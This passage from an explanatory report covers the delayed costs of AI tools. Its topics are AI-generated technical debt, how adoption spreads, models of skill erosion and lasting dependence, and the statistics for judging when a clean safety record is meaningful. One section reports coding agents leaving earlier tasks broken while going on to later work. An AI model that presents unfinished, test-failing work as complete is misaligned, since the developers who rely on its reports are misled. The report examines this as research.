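| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers kept fixing issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The flat pattern suggests that developers fix most issues soon after they appear and fix few of the rest later. But each row covers different commits, so differences between projects or tools could hide a gradual decline.

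Some of the lasting flaws were more serious than an unused variable. In one project, the agent Devin added a reference to something that did not exist, which would crash the program whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. An organization that tracks only the total number of warnings could see little change while its more dangerous problems accumulate.

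These figures don't show that AI leaves more debt than people do, because the study has no human comparison. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues thought such a comparison would be unreliable, since developers often use AI without labelling the result. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to avoid this problem by giving agents tasks that developers completed before 2021, when AI wrote little or none of the code, and comparing the two sets of solutions. They also intend to test whether debt builds up faster over successive releases when agents do the work. They have not yet published results.

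Researchers can also measure how soon someone rewrites a line of code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 projects and found that developers did not change agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that, within the same projects, lines from GitHub Copilot were about a third less likely to change than human lines. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the difference could be due to chance. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers counted.

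These results count against the idea that AI-written code is so poor that teams soon have to replace it. But a line of code may last because it works well, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody dares to change it.

### Do other developers find AI-assisted code harder to change?

Warnings, complexity scores and survival rates are all *proxies*, or stand-ins, for the time and risk involved in the next change, which are harder to measure. All of them can mislead. When two members of Liu and Widyasari's team checked 99 of the reported issues by hand, 14 were false alarms. Researchers designed complexity scores for code that people write and read, and He and colleagues doubt that the scores are always a fair measure of AI-written code. A team could also improve its scores without making the code easier to work on.

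Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured the time directly. In the first stage, 76 people added a feature to a small recipe web application, about half of them with AI. In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new people one of these solutions to extend without AI. Nearly all the participants were professional developers.

AI users finished the first stage about 31% faster, but people used AI only if they already preferred to, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the second stage, people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited unassisted code, but this difference could easily be chance. The two groups' code scored about the same on CodeHealth, a maintainability measure sold by CodeScene, which employs Borg.

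That is an early saving with no visible later harm, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The data are compatible with AI-assisted code being anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower to extend. A 38-minute slowdown would be about a fifth, similar to what He and colleagues' coefficients imply for a 42% rise in complexity. With 75 people, the researchers had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a small difference.

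The experiment also tested only one later change, whereas technical debt builds up over many. If AI harms a project mainly by adding too much code, most of the harm would appear only after months of additions. The first stage showed a possible sign of this. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library, to build the same feature as everyone else. This is a good reason not to treat lines added as a measure of benefit.

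Like the Cursor study, the experiment used tools from 2024. Many developers now let an AI do most of the work on its own, but few participants did.

### Can better agents repay the debt?

Better agents could write cleaner code, repair old code, or handle messy code well enough that the mess matters less. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether agents' changes make their own later work harder. They took 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own.

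The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own work. When the researchers also required the features from earlier tasks to keep working, the gap grew to 14 points. In two-thirds of the cases where agents built on their own work, the code they started from already failed tests for earlier tasks. When that code passed all of those tests, the disadvantage disappeared.

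The debt in this experiment was mostly work that the agents had not finished correctly, rather than code that was hard to build on. This is encouraging, because a broken feature is easier to detect and fix than a bad design. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure earlier tests still pass before calling a change complete. However, the researchers judged the work with tests that the agents never saw, and a company can follow this advice only for behaviour that somebody has written a test for. Three tasks are also too few to show how a design deteriorates over years.

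*SlopCodeBench* (2026) had 15 models extend their own programs in stages. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, and the code became more verbose in about as many. Better instructions reduced the initial structural problems by up to 62%, but the code still got worse with each stage. A pilot that inspected only the first version would therefore overestimate how much good instructions help.

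Agents can repair some of this if a tool identifies the problems. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, cite earlier findings that agents asked to tidy code mostly make superficial edits, such as renaming variables. They asked an agent to improve 24,620 short programs, once on its own and once with a tool that reported CodeHealth scores and specific problems. With the tool, the share of programs the agent improved without breaking them was 21 to 26 percentage points higher.

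For these repairs, the agent used three to five times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. It also created some new problems in how parts of the code depended on each other. For the least healthy programs, the reports lowered the success rate because the more ambitious repairs more often broke something. This suggests that a team should start repairing early, while the code is still in fairly good shape. However, the researchers judged success partly by the score the agent was trying to raise, and they used a small open model on single-file programs. A stronger agent might do much better, but a large business system would be a harder test.

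Even if agents do all the work, messy code still costs money. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* examined 465 pull requests written by agents and found that the health of the existing code helped predict how many tokens an agent needed to review them. Keeping each change small did not make up for poor code. Technical debt may therefore appear as a larger AI bill instead of longer hours for developers.

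It isn't clear how far today's best agents have changed the balance between early savings and later costs. The records analysed by He, Agarwal and Liu and their respective colleagues end in August 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, respectively, and the more recent experiments cover short sequences of tasks, not years of work on one system. If the newest agents can change complicated code quickly and safely, complexity may slow a project much less than it did in 2025. But a company might then have code that only agents can work on, and it would have to pay to simplify that code before it could stop using them.

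## Why does use spread before the harm can be seen?

Use of an AI tool spreads early because people notice within days that it saves them time, and whoever introduced it gets the credit. The harms take months to appear and often fall on other people. By the time anyone traces a harm to the tool, most of the organization may be using it, and some staff may have lost the skills they would need to work without it.

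### How fast use is growing

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using some form of AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

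Older American figures are not comparable with these because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and when it broadened the question, measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). An executive order has since led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, so later figures may not be comparable either.

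Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. But this use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their work time using it, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. According to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), a study by Gallup and two other organizations found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly.

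Company size explains part of the gap between the share of businesses that use AI and the share of workers whose employers use it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of US businesses used AI but 78% of the workforce had an employer that did. Businesses with 250 or more employees are under 1% of all businesses but provide 56% of the jobs. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, and the 18% rose only to 32%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as use. Allen points out that executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

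Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 which found that a significant amount of AI use at work took place without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, now that so many executives report using AI. But hidden use can still spoil an evaluation. If staff have used chatbots on their own accounts for a year before the official pilot, their exposure begins a year before the observation window, and the "before" measurements describe people who may already rely on AI.

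### How many people are exposed when someone notices

Suppose a tool spreads through an organization along an S-shaped, or *logistic*, curve. Growth is slow while there are few users to recommend the tool, fastest when half the staff use it, and slow again when few non-users remain. If use rises from 5% of staff at the start to 95% after 24 months, the share using the tool after *t* months is

1 / (1 + 19^(1 − *t*/12)).

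The formula uses 19 because an organization at 5% use has 19 non-users for every user. After 6 months, the exponent is one half. The square root of 19 is about 4.36, so the share of users is 1/(1 + 4.36), or 19%. After 18 months, the share is 81%.

| When the organization recognizes the harm | Staff using the tool | Total use so far, per 1,000 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 6 | 19% | 630 person-months |
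| Month 12 | 50% | 2,620 person-months |
| Month 18 | 81% | 6,630 person-months |
| Month 24 | 95% | 12,000 person-months |

If an organization recognizes the harm after 18 months instead of 6, the tool will have about four times as many users and about ten times as much total use. Around month 12, about another 6% of the staff start using the tool each month.

Many of the people using a tool when its harm is discovered will not have suffered that harm yet. Suppose the harm takes 12 months of use to develop, and someone traces it to the tool in month 18. Only the 19% of staff who started by month 6 have used the tool for that long. Another 63% have used it for less time. If the harm begins only after a full year of use, the organization can protect this second group by withdrawing the tool. If it builds up from the first day, as technical debt does, they already have part of it.

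AI spreads much more slowly between businesses. A logistic curve through the two ONS figures would take about 12 years to climb from 5% to 95%, and one through the two American figures would take almost the same time. Two points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and these surveys count any use of AI rather than use of one tool. Still, a harm that takes 18 months to recognize would be noticed late in a two-year rollout but early in a twelve-year one. An organization may therefore learn more from others that adopted the tool earlier than from its own first users, provided those earlier adopters look for the harm and report it.

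### Who gets the credit and who pays

Employees can report the benefits of a tool themselves. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that US employees who use AI at work describe gains in speed and creativity. Frequent users also told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

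People can be wrong about these benefits. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved since then, but a team that adopts one because it feels faster could still make the same mistake.

The benefits are harder to see at the level of a whole company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of their companies used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI use can therefore spread before companies have measured its benefits, let alone its harms.

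The person who chose the tool may also leave before the harm appears. In the earlier example, where the tool's net gain falls back to zero by month 36, a manager who leaves after a year can point to a gain of 120 units. The successor loses all of it over the next two years and looks like the worse manager.

The harm can also fall on other teams or customers. The future workforce is especially hard to protect because no single employer has much reason to try. Suppose an accounting firm saves 10 units by giving AI the work on which trainees used to learn, and the resulting shortage of experienced accountants later costs the local profession 30. If 20 similar firms share that cost equally, the firm loses only 1.5 and gains 8.5 overall. But if all 20 firms do the same, each saves 10 and loses 30.

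Competition adds to the pressure. Rohde argues that companies feel they must automate before their rivals gain an advantage. A company that waits could lose customers to a cheaper rival long before the harms of the rival's tool appear, so it might adopt the tool even if it expected those harms. Rohde is reasoning from incentives and offers no new data on how often companies behave this way.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, proves a more general result: under certain assumptions, private users adopt more AI than is best for society. Adaptive capacity here means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by searching, testing and correcting mistakes themselves. The value of using an amount *a* of AI is

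*B*(*a*) + *β* × *H*(*a*),

where *B* is the present benefit, *H* is the future value of the capacity that remains, and *β* is the weight given to that future. Battu assumes that private users, such as firms, have a smaller *β* than society does. At the amount of use a firm prefers, the present benefit of slightly more AI exactly equals the future loss as the firm counts it. Society counts the same loss more heavily, so it would prefer less use.

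For example, suppose staff already use AI for *a* hours a week, and one more hour is worth 10 − *a* units now but destroys future capacity worth 4 units. If the firm bears only 1 unit of that loss, the best level of use is 9 hours a week for the firm and 6 for society.

The proof requires that AI replaces people's own exploration, and that the firm and society each have a single best amount of use, low enough that capacity doesn't collapse. The difference in *β* makes adoption excessive, but Battu assumes this difference rather than measuring it. If AI instead helped people explore, for instance by suggesting rival explanations for them to test, more use would build capacity, and by the same reasoning firms would use too little AI.

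### How a period of low prices could leave lasting dependence

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models why people might keep using a tool after it becomes too expensive or its harms become known.

Everyone in the model does the same task, either alone or with AI. People who work alone earn an amount equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1. People who use AI earn the same benefit *b* whatever their skill, and *b* is larger when the tool costs less. Skill rises towards 1 while someone works alone and falls towards 0 while they rely on AI.

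From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working. They are more likely to copy a colleague who is doing well. Copying does not transfer skill, so someone who gives up AI after seeing an expert do well without it starts with whatever skill they have left.

If *x* is the share of people using AI and *m* is the average skill of those working alone, the speed at which use grows is proportional to

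*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*).

If the gap between *b* and *m* were constant, this formula would produce an S-curve like the one above, but the gap changes as people gain and lose skill. Use rises while AI yields more than the average person working alone, and falls when it yields less.

A workforce of experts, whose skill is 1, adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. With Lambiotte's standard settings, a workforce that fully relies on AI goes back only if *b* falls below about 0.32. Anyone who stops using AI earns little until they have relearned the task, so they attract few imitators and may soon give up. Between 0.32 and 1, full expertise and full reliance on AI are both stable. At *b* = 0.6, for example, people who all use AI earn 0.6 each. They would earn 1 each if they were all experts, but imitation cannot return them to that state.

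Lambiotte simulated a vendor's temporary price cut by raising the benefit of AI, *b*, from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. The simulated workforce began with little AI use, and Lambiotte made 2% of people's decisions random, so that they did not depend on anyone's results. When the higher benefit lasted 15 units of time, people went back to working alone in all 20 simulations. When it lasted 16 units, they stayed with AI in 30% of the simulations, and with 17 units they stayed with it in all of them.

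If people reconsider how they work about once a week, 16 units is about four months, hardly longer than many pilots. But that assumes skills change substantially in about five weeks, which seems fast for a doctor or an engineer. The low price has to last about three times as long as skills take to change, so if skills took a year to change, and people reconsidered less often to match, it would have to last about three years.

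The lasting dependence comes entirely from skill erosion. Without it, people could work as well alone as before, and they would drop the tool as soon as *b* fell below 1. Relearning faster makes it easier to go back, and doubling its speed raises the value of *b* at which people return to working alone from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster erosion does not change this value, but it shortens the period of low prices needed to cause dependence, from 37 units of time to 11 across the rates that Lambiotte tried. Retraining should therefore help people leave a tool, while a tool that keeps its users thinking gives the organization more time to stop using it before dependence sets in.

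Who still has the skill also matters. Lambiotte found that workforces with the same AI use and the same average skill could end up at opposite extremes. In one set of simulations, skill held by people working without AI was about three times as effective at bringing others back to working that way as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was still fading. This is a reason to keep some people working regularly without the tool rather than rely on its users' remaining skill.

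Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so its thresholds are not predictions. The model assumes that everyone can copy anyone, nobody looks ahead, and AI is equally useful to experts and beginners. It also leaves out that real employers can order a return to the old way of working, pay for retraining and accept low output in the meantime.

### Two related models of skill loss

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related model, published in October, a month before Lambiotte's. It gives more attention to a force that works against adoption. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and therefore less valuable. In the simplest version of the model, there can be two stable outcomes only if the most that people can lose through fading skill is clearly greater than this loss from similarity. In the main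 example, the loss from fading skill is up to 1 and the loss from similarity is up to 0.25. AI use jumps when its benefit rises past 0.925, and drops back only when the benefit falls below 0.325.

This result depends heavily on how much skill people can lose. The Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection rate fell by about a fifth after AI was introduced, and AI may not have caused all of that. If reliance on AI could never remove more than a fifth of people's skill, the loss would be smaller than the harm from similarity, and the example would have only one stable outcome. Without the harm from similarity, there could still be two stable outcomes, but only while AI-assisted work was worth roughly 80% to 100% of an expert's. This is only a rough check, because a detection rate is not the same as skill in the model, but it suggests that lasting dependence needs a larger loss of skill than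 anyone has yet measured in experienced doctors.

Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output could make dependence harder to reverse. The drawbacks of similar output are one reason people would return to working without AI, and variety reduces those drawbacks.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who each choose how hard to work by weighing today's results against today's effort, without imitating one another. Effort builds skill, and skill fades over time. Better AI lets people get acceptable results with less effort, so the workforce gradually becomes less skilled.

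Suppose 60% of a claims office's staff are highly skilled and complete 20 cases a day, while the others complete 10, for an average of 16. A better tool raises the skilled workers to 22 cases, but the others stay at 10 because they use it to save effort. A pilot would show the average rising to 17.2. If less practice then reduces the skilled share to 40%, the average falls to 14.8, even though workers at each skill level complete at least as many cases as before.

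Aouad and colleagues prove that better AI can lower long-run output if skills fade quickly and depend strongly enough on effort. If skills hardly fade, almost everyone ends up highly skilled and the decline disappears. The researchers think the decline is more likely for newly learned or advanced skills than for basic ones. In the main version of their model, people consider only the present, but output can also fall when people look ahead.

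| Model | Result | Assumption that carries it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battu | Firms use more AI than is best for society | AI replaces exploration, and firms give future capacity less weight than society does |
| Lambiotte | A temporary fall in price leaves lasting dependence | Skill erodes with AI use, and people copy whoever is doing well now |
| Frigerio and colleagues | High and low AI use can both be stable | The effect of lost skill outweighs the falling value of similar work |
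| Aouad and colleagues | Better AI can lower long-run output | Skill depends on effort and fades quickly |

Lasting loss can also occur in Battu's model, for a different reason. Battu assumes that capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because the organization has also lost its mentors and working routines. In the numerical example, however, stopping AI use is enough for capacity to recover unless capacity has fallen below about 5% of its maximum.

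Battu proposes an experiment that could show whether past use matters in this way. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same level of AI use by different routes, for example six months of heavy use followed by light use, or light use throughout. They would then give all the teams unfamiliar problems. If the teams did equally well, only their present use would matter. If the formerly heavy users did worse and retraining closed the gap, that would be good evidence that an organization cannot undo the harm just by using the tool less.

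## How long must one watch before an absence of harm means anything?

An organization has to watch until any harm the tool causes would probably have occurred and somebody would have noticed it. Before then, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, however many people use the tool. The wait depends mostly on how long the harm takes to develop and how many people started using the tool early.

### The rule of three

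Suppose a tool harms each user with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* users all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a risk of 1% and 100 users, that chance is 37%, so a clean record would be no surprise. To find the largest risk that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

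Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. If 1,000 people have used a tool without harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, though the true risk may be far lower, or zero.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when keyhole surgery was growing rapidly and some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications. The same arithmetic gives the number of cases a test needs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that an AI tool that reads amounts and account numbers from financial documents needs about 2,995 error-free readings to bring the upper limit on its error rate below 1 in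 1,000.

Those readings have to be independent. If the AI misreads one supplier's invoice layout, it will probably misread all of that supplier's invoices, so 2,995 readings from ten suppliers are much weaker evidence than 2,995 from a thousand. Someone also has to be able to recognize the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If staff recognize only half the harms, 1,000 users count as 500 and the limit doubles to 0.6%.

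### Why recent users hardly count

The rule of three counts someone who started yesterday the same as someone who started two years ago. That makes sense for a harm that occurs on first use, but it can be badly wrong for a delayed one.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a tool at an even rate over a year. Any harm is equally likely to occur at any time between months 6 and 24 of a person's use, and is noticed immediately. At month 12, no harm has appeared. The 500 people who started in the last six months could not have been harmed yet, so they count as zero. Someone who started nine months ago is 3 months into an 18-month danger period, and so counts as one-sixth of a user watched for the full 24 months. The first user counts as one-third. The 500 earlier users count as one-sixth each on average, or about 83 users in total.

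This total is the *effective exposure*, and it replaces *n* in the rule of three. The upper limit is 3/83, or 3.6%, twelve times the 0.3% that a simple count of users would give. The effective exposure rises to 333 at month 18 and 667 at month 24. It reaches 1,000 only at month 36, when the last person to join has used the tool for two years.

More users can make up for some of the missing time. With 12,000 people joining over the year instead of 1,000, the limit at month 12 would be 0.3%. Before month 6, however, even a million users would count as zero. If people also took six months to trace each harm to the tool, as in the housing office example, the effective exposure would still be zero at month 12.

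Epidemiologists use this correction early in an outbreak, when some patients who have only just fallen ill will still die. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) applied it to the first 42 confirmed cases of swine flu in the United States, none of which had been fatal by then. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 7% on the death rate. Allowing for an average of nine days between first symptoms and death raised the limit to 21.2%, so the 42 patients provided only as much evidence as fewer than 13 patients whose outcomes were known.

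They also tested the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the final death rate was already known. With data only up to March 27, it estimated the rate at 18.1%, close to the final 17.2%. Estimates from the first days were too high, however. The researchers also already knew how long SARS usually took to kill, and nobody has comparable figures for most harms from AI tools.

Fast growth makes the problem worse, because recent users always outnumber earlier ones. Nishiura and colleagues show that if use grows exponentially at rate *r*, and the delay before harm follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*, each user counts on average as 1/(1 + *rT*) of a user watched long enough for any harm to appear. If use of a tool doubles every three months and the harm takes a year on average, that fraction is 27%. It does not improve while use keeps growing at the same rate.

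### How much should a clean record change one's mind?

An upper limit takes no account of how plausible the harm was in the first place. Bayes' theorem does. Let *m* be the probability, judged beforehand, that the tool causes a particular harm, and let *f* be the probability that such a harm would have shown itself by now if it were real. If there are no false alarms, the probability of harm after a clean record is

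*m*(1 − *f*) / (*m*(1 − *f*) + 1 − *m*).

Suppose *m* is 20%. If *f* is 0.1, a clean record lowers the probability of harm only slightly, to 18%. If *f* is 0.9, the probability falls to 2.4%.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why "nobody has found any side effects" is sometimes a good argument and sometimes a poor one. In their example, the organizer of an office picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. Smith is probably coming if everyone else has replied, but the report means very little if nobody has replied yet. A manager who hears no complaints about an AI tool should likewise ask how many complaints would have arrived by now if something were wrong.

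Effective exposure gives a way to estimate *f*. If the harm would eventually affect a share *p* of users, and the effective exposure is *k*, then *f* is about 1 − e^(−*kp*). With the 1,000 users above at month 12, *k* is 83:

| Share of users the harm would eventually affect | Chance that at least one case would have appeared (*f*) | Probability of harm, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 98% | 0.4% |
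| 1% | 57% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 19% |

A clean record that almost rules out a harm to one user in 20 is very little evidence against a harm to one in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds a similar difference in safety tests that try to provoke AI models into harmful answers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter.

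Kaur also shows that a more revealing test can provide far more evidence than a larger one. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of flagging an unsafe model and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. By the same reasoning, an organization worried about lost skills may learn more from one well-designed test of unassisted performance than from another year without complaints.

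Adding users does not raise *f* when everyone's harm depends on the same event. If AI-written payroll code fails only at the end of the tax year, *f* is zero until then, whether ten companies use the code or ten thousand.

Some people want to avoid the prior probability *m* because it is partly a matter of judgement. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using existing knowledge, because supposedly neutral priors can conflict. With an effective exposure of 83 and no harm, for example, one standard neutral prior gives an average risk of 1.2% and another gives 0.6%. They also warn against using the upper limit in later calculations in order to be cautious. An organization that plans for harm to 3.6% of its users, when that is only the upper limit, might reject a tool that is probably safe.

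### When the harm is a change in a rate

Many delayed harms also happen without AI. Endoscopists already miss some growths, and developers already write some faulty code, so an evaluation has to look for a change in the rate of harm rather than for no harm at all. That rate will also vary a little by chance from one period to the next.

The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. For a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed in each period is about

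(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the Polish colonoscopy study, unassisted detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall of that size requires 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 cases before the tool arrives and 820 after.

Detecting a smaller change takes many more cases, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number needed. A fall of three points would take about 3,400 cases per period to detect, compared with 820 for a fall of six. The Polish centres recorded about 265 unassisted procedures a month before they introduced the AI. At that pace, they could collect 820 cases in about three months but would need 13 months to collect 3,400. They would also need an equally long record from before the AI. So a harm of this size can take over a year to confirm,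 even if it begins on the first day.

Researchers can easily plan too small a study. Pedersen and colleagues wanted to detect a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35% in each of two groups of Norwegian doctors, one experienced and one less experienced. They planned 688 procedures per phase for each group, but the sample-size formula gives about 1,370. At the planned size, the study had only about an even chance of detecting the rise in each group. They later enlarged the study, but the less experienced group still had only 476 procedures in the final phase.

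### Cases that resemble one another

The formula treats cases as independent, but a hundred procedures by one doctor provide less information than one procedure by each of a hundred doctors. Statisticians therefore multiply the required number of cases by 1 + (*c* − 1)*ρ*, where *c* is the number of cases per doctor and *ρ* measures how much more alike one doctor's cases are than cases from different doctors.

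Even a tiny *ρ* can substantially increase the number of procedures a trial needs. *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate* describes a trial designed to detect a rise from 10% to 12.5% in how often doctors found these polyps. The basic formula gives about 2,500 procedures per group. With 100 procedures per doctor and a *ρ* of 0.005, that number rises by half, so the researchers calculated that they needed 38 doctors in each group. They raised this to 48 in case a fifth of them dropped out.

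The correlation can be much higher. Before they had AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates ranged from 12% to 37%, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.05, although some of the variation may come from their patients. Suppose a hospital network compares 19 doctors who use AI with 19 who don't. At that *ρ*, each group provides as much information as at most 19/0.05 = 380 independent cases, however many procedures the doctors do. Even ten years of watching wouldn't get the network to 820, so it would need to include more doctors.

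Comparing the same doctors before and after, as the Polish and Norwegian researchers did, removes much of this problem because stable differences between doctors cancel out. Some of it remains because some doctors may lose more skill than others.

### Other changes during the wait

A longer window includes more cases, but it also allows more time for other conditions to change. Sánchez lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations for the Polish result, which came from comparing one three-month period with the next. Comparing the same months in successive years would control for seasonal variation, but much else at a hospital can change in a year.

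The Norwegian results show how much a gradual change in patients can matter. Patients who come for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer often have new polyps, and their share of the experienced doctors' patients fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. Even if the doctors had remained just as good at finding polyps in each type of patient, this change would have lowered their detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The observed fall was 1.1 points. More procedures would have made both numbers more precise, but would not have shown how much of the fall, if any, came from the AI. To find that out, an organization needs to record the type of case or keep a comparison group.

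### Looking at the data again and again

Managers rarely wait until the end of a trial to look at its results. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates the chance of a false alarm when researchers test repeatedly and stop as soon as a difference looks significant. The chance is 5% with one look, 8% with two, 14% with five, and 19% with ten.

The remedy is to fix the number of looks beforehand and set a stricter threshold for each. With five looks, the *p*-value must be below about 0.016 each time instead of 0.05. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would be significant in a single test, but not at the last of five planned looks.

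Technology companies have the same problem when they test new features. *Let Them Peek* (2026), from Meta, observes that staff often monitor experiments continuously and stop them early, and it proposes designs that allow for this. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) developed *p*-values that remain valid whenever someone decides to stop, although the same amount of data then supports a weaker conclusion.

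A manager who checks for delayed harm every month and stops at the first reassuring result will usually stop too early, because a single month rarely contains enough cases to reveal a problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a stopping rule for testers. They keep a running upper limit on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they have not seen before, and stop when it falls below a threshold chosen in advance. They can check the limit as often as they like without invalidating it. But the method counts failures as each input is run, so testers could still stop before a delayed harm has had time to occur.

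### Users who leave

When people stop using a tool, an organization may miss harms that would have appeared later. In animal studies of cancer, many animals die of other causes before a tumour would have had time to grow. *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates* describes a standard correction that weights each tumour-free animal by the cube of the fraction of the study it survived. An animal that dies halfway through without a tumour counts as one-eighth of an animal. An organization can similarly give less weight to unharmed staff who leave early, using whatever it knows about how long the harm takes to appear.

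The rule of three works here only if the people who stop using the tool are otherwise like those who continue. Suppose 1,000 people try a tool, 100 give it up, and the other 900 use it for long enough without harm. The rule puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at 3/900, or 0.33%. But if just five of the 100 left because the tool had harmed them, the true rate is at least 0.5%. Asking people why they left is therefore more useful than recruiting another hundred users.

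The staff who depend most on a tool may refuse to work without it. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. It concluded that the experiment did not reliably measure how much AI speeds developers up and probably understated the effect. A voluntary test of unassisted performance could go wrong in the same way, because the people who had lost the most skill would have the most reason to stay away.

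### Tools that change during the wait

Vendors often replace an AI model before anyone has used it for long enough to reveal a slow harm. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 only 12 to 14 months after the dates in their names, although the small Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25 months. If a harm occurs between months 6 and 24 of use, someone who used a model for all 13 months of its life would count as 39% of a user. Even 1,000 such users could never bring the upper limit for that model below about 0.8%.

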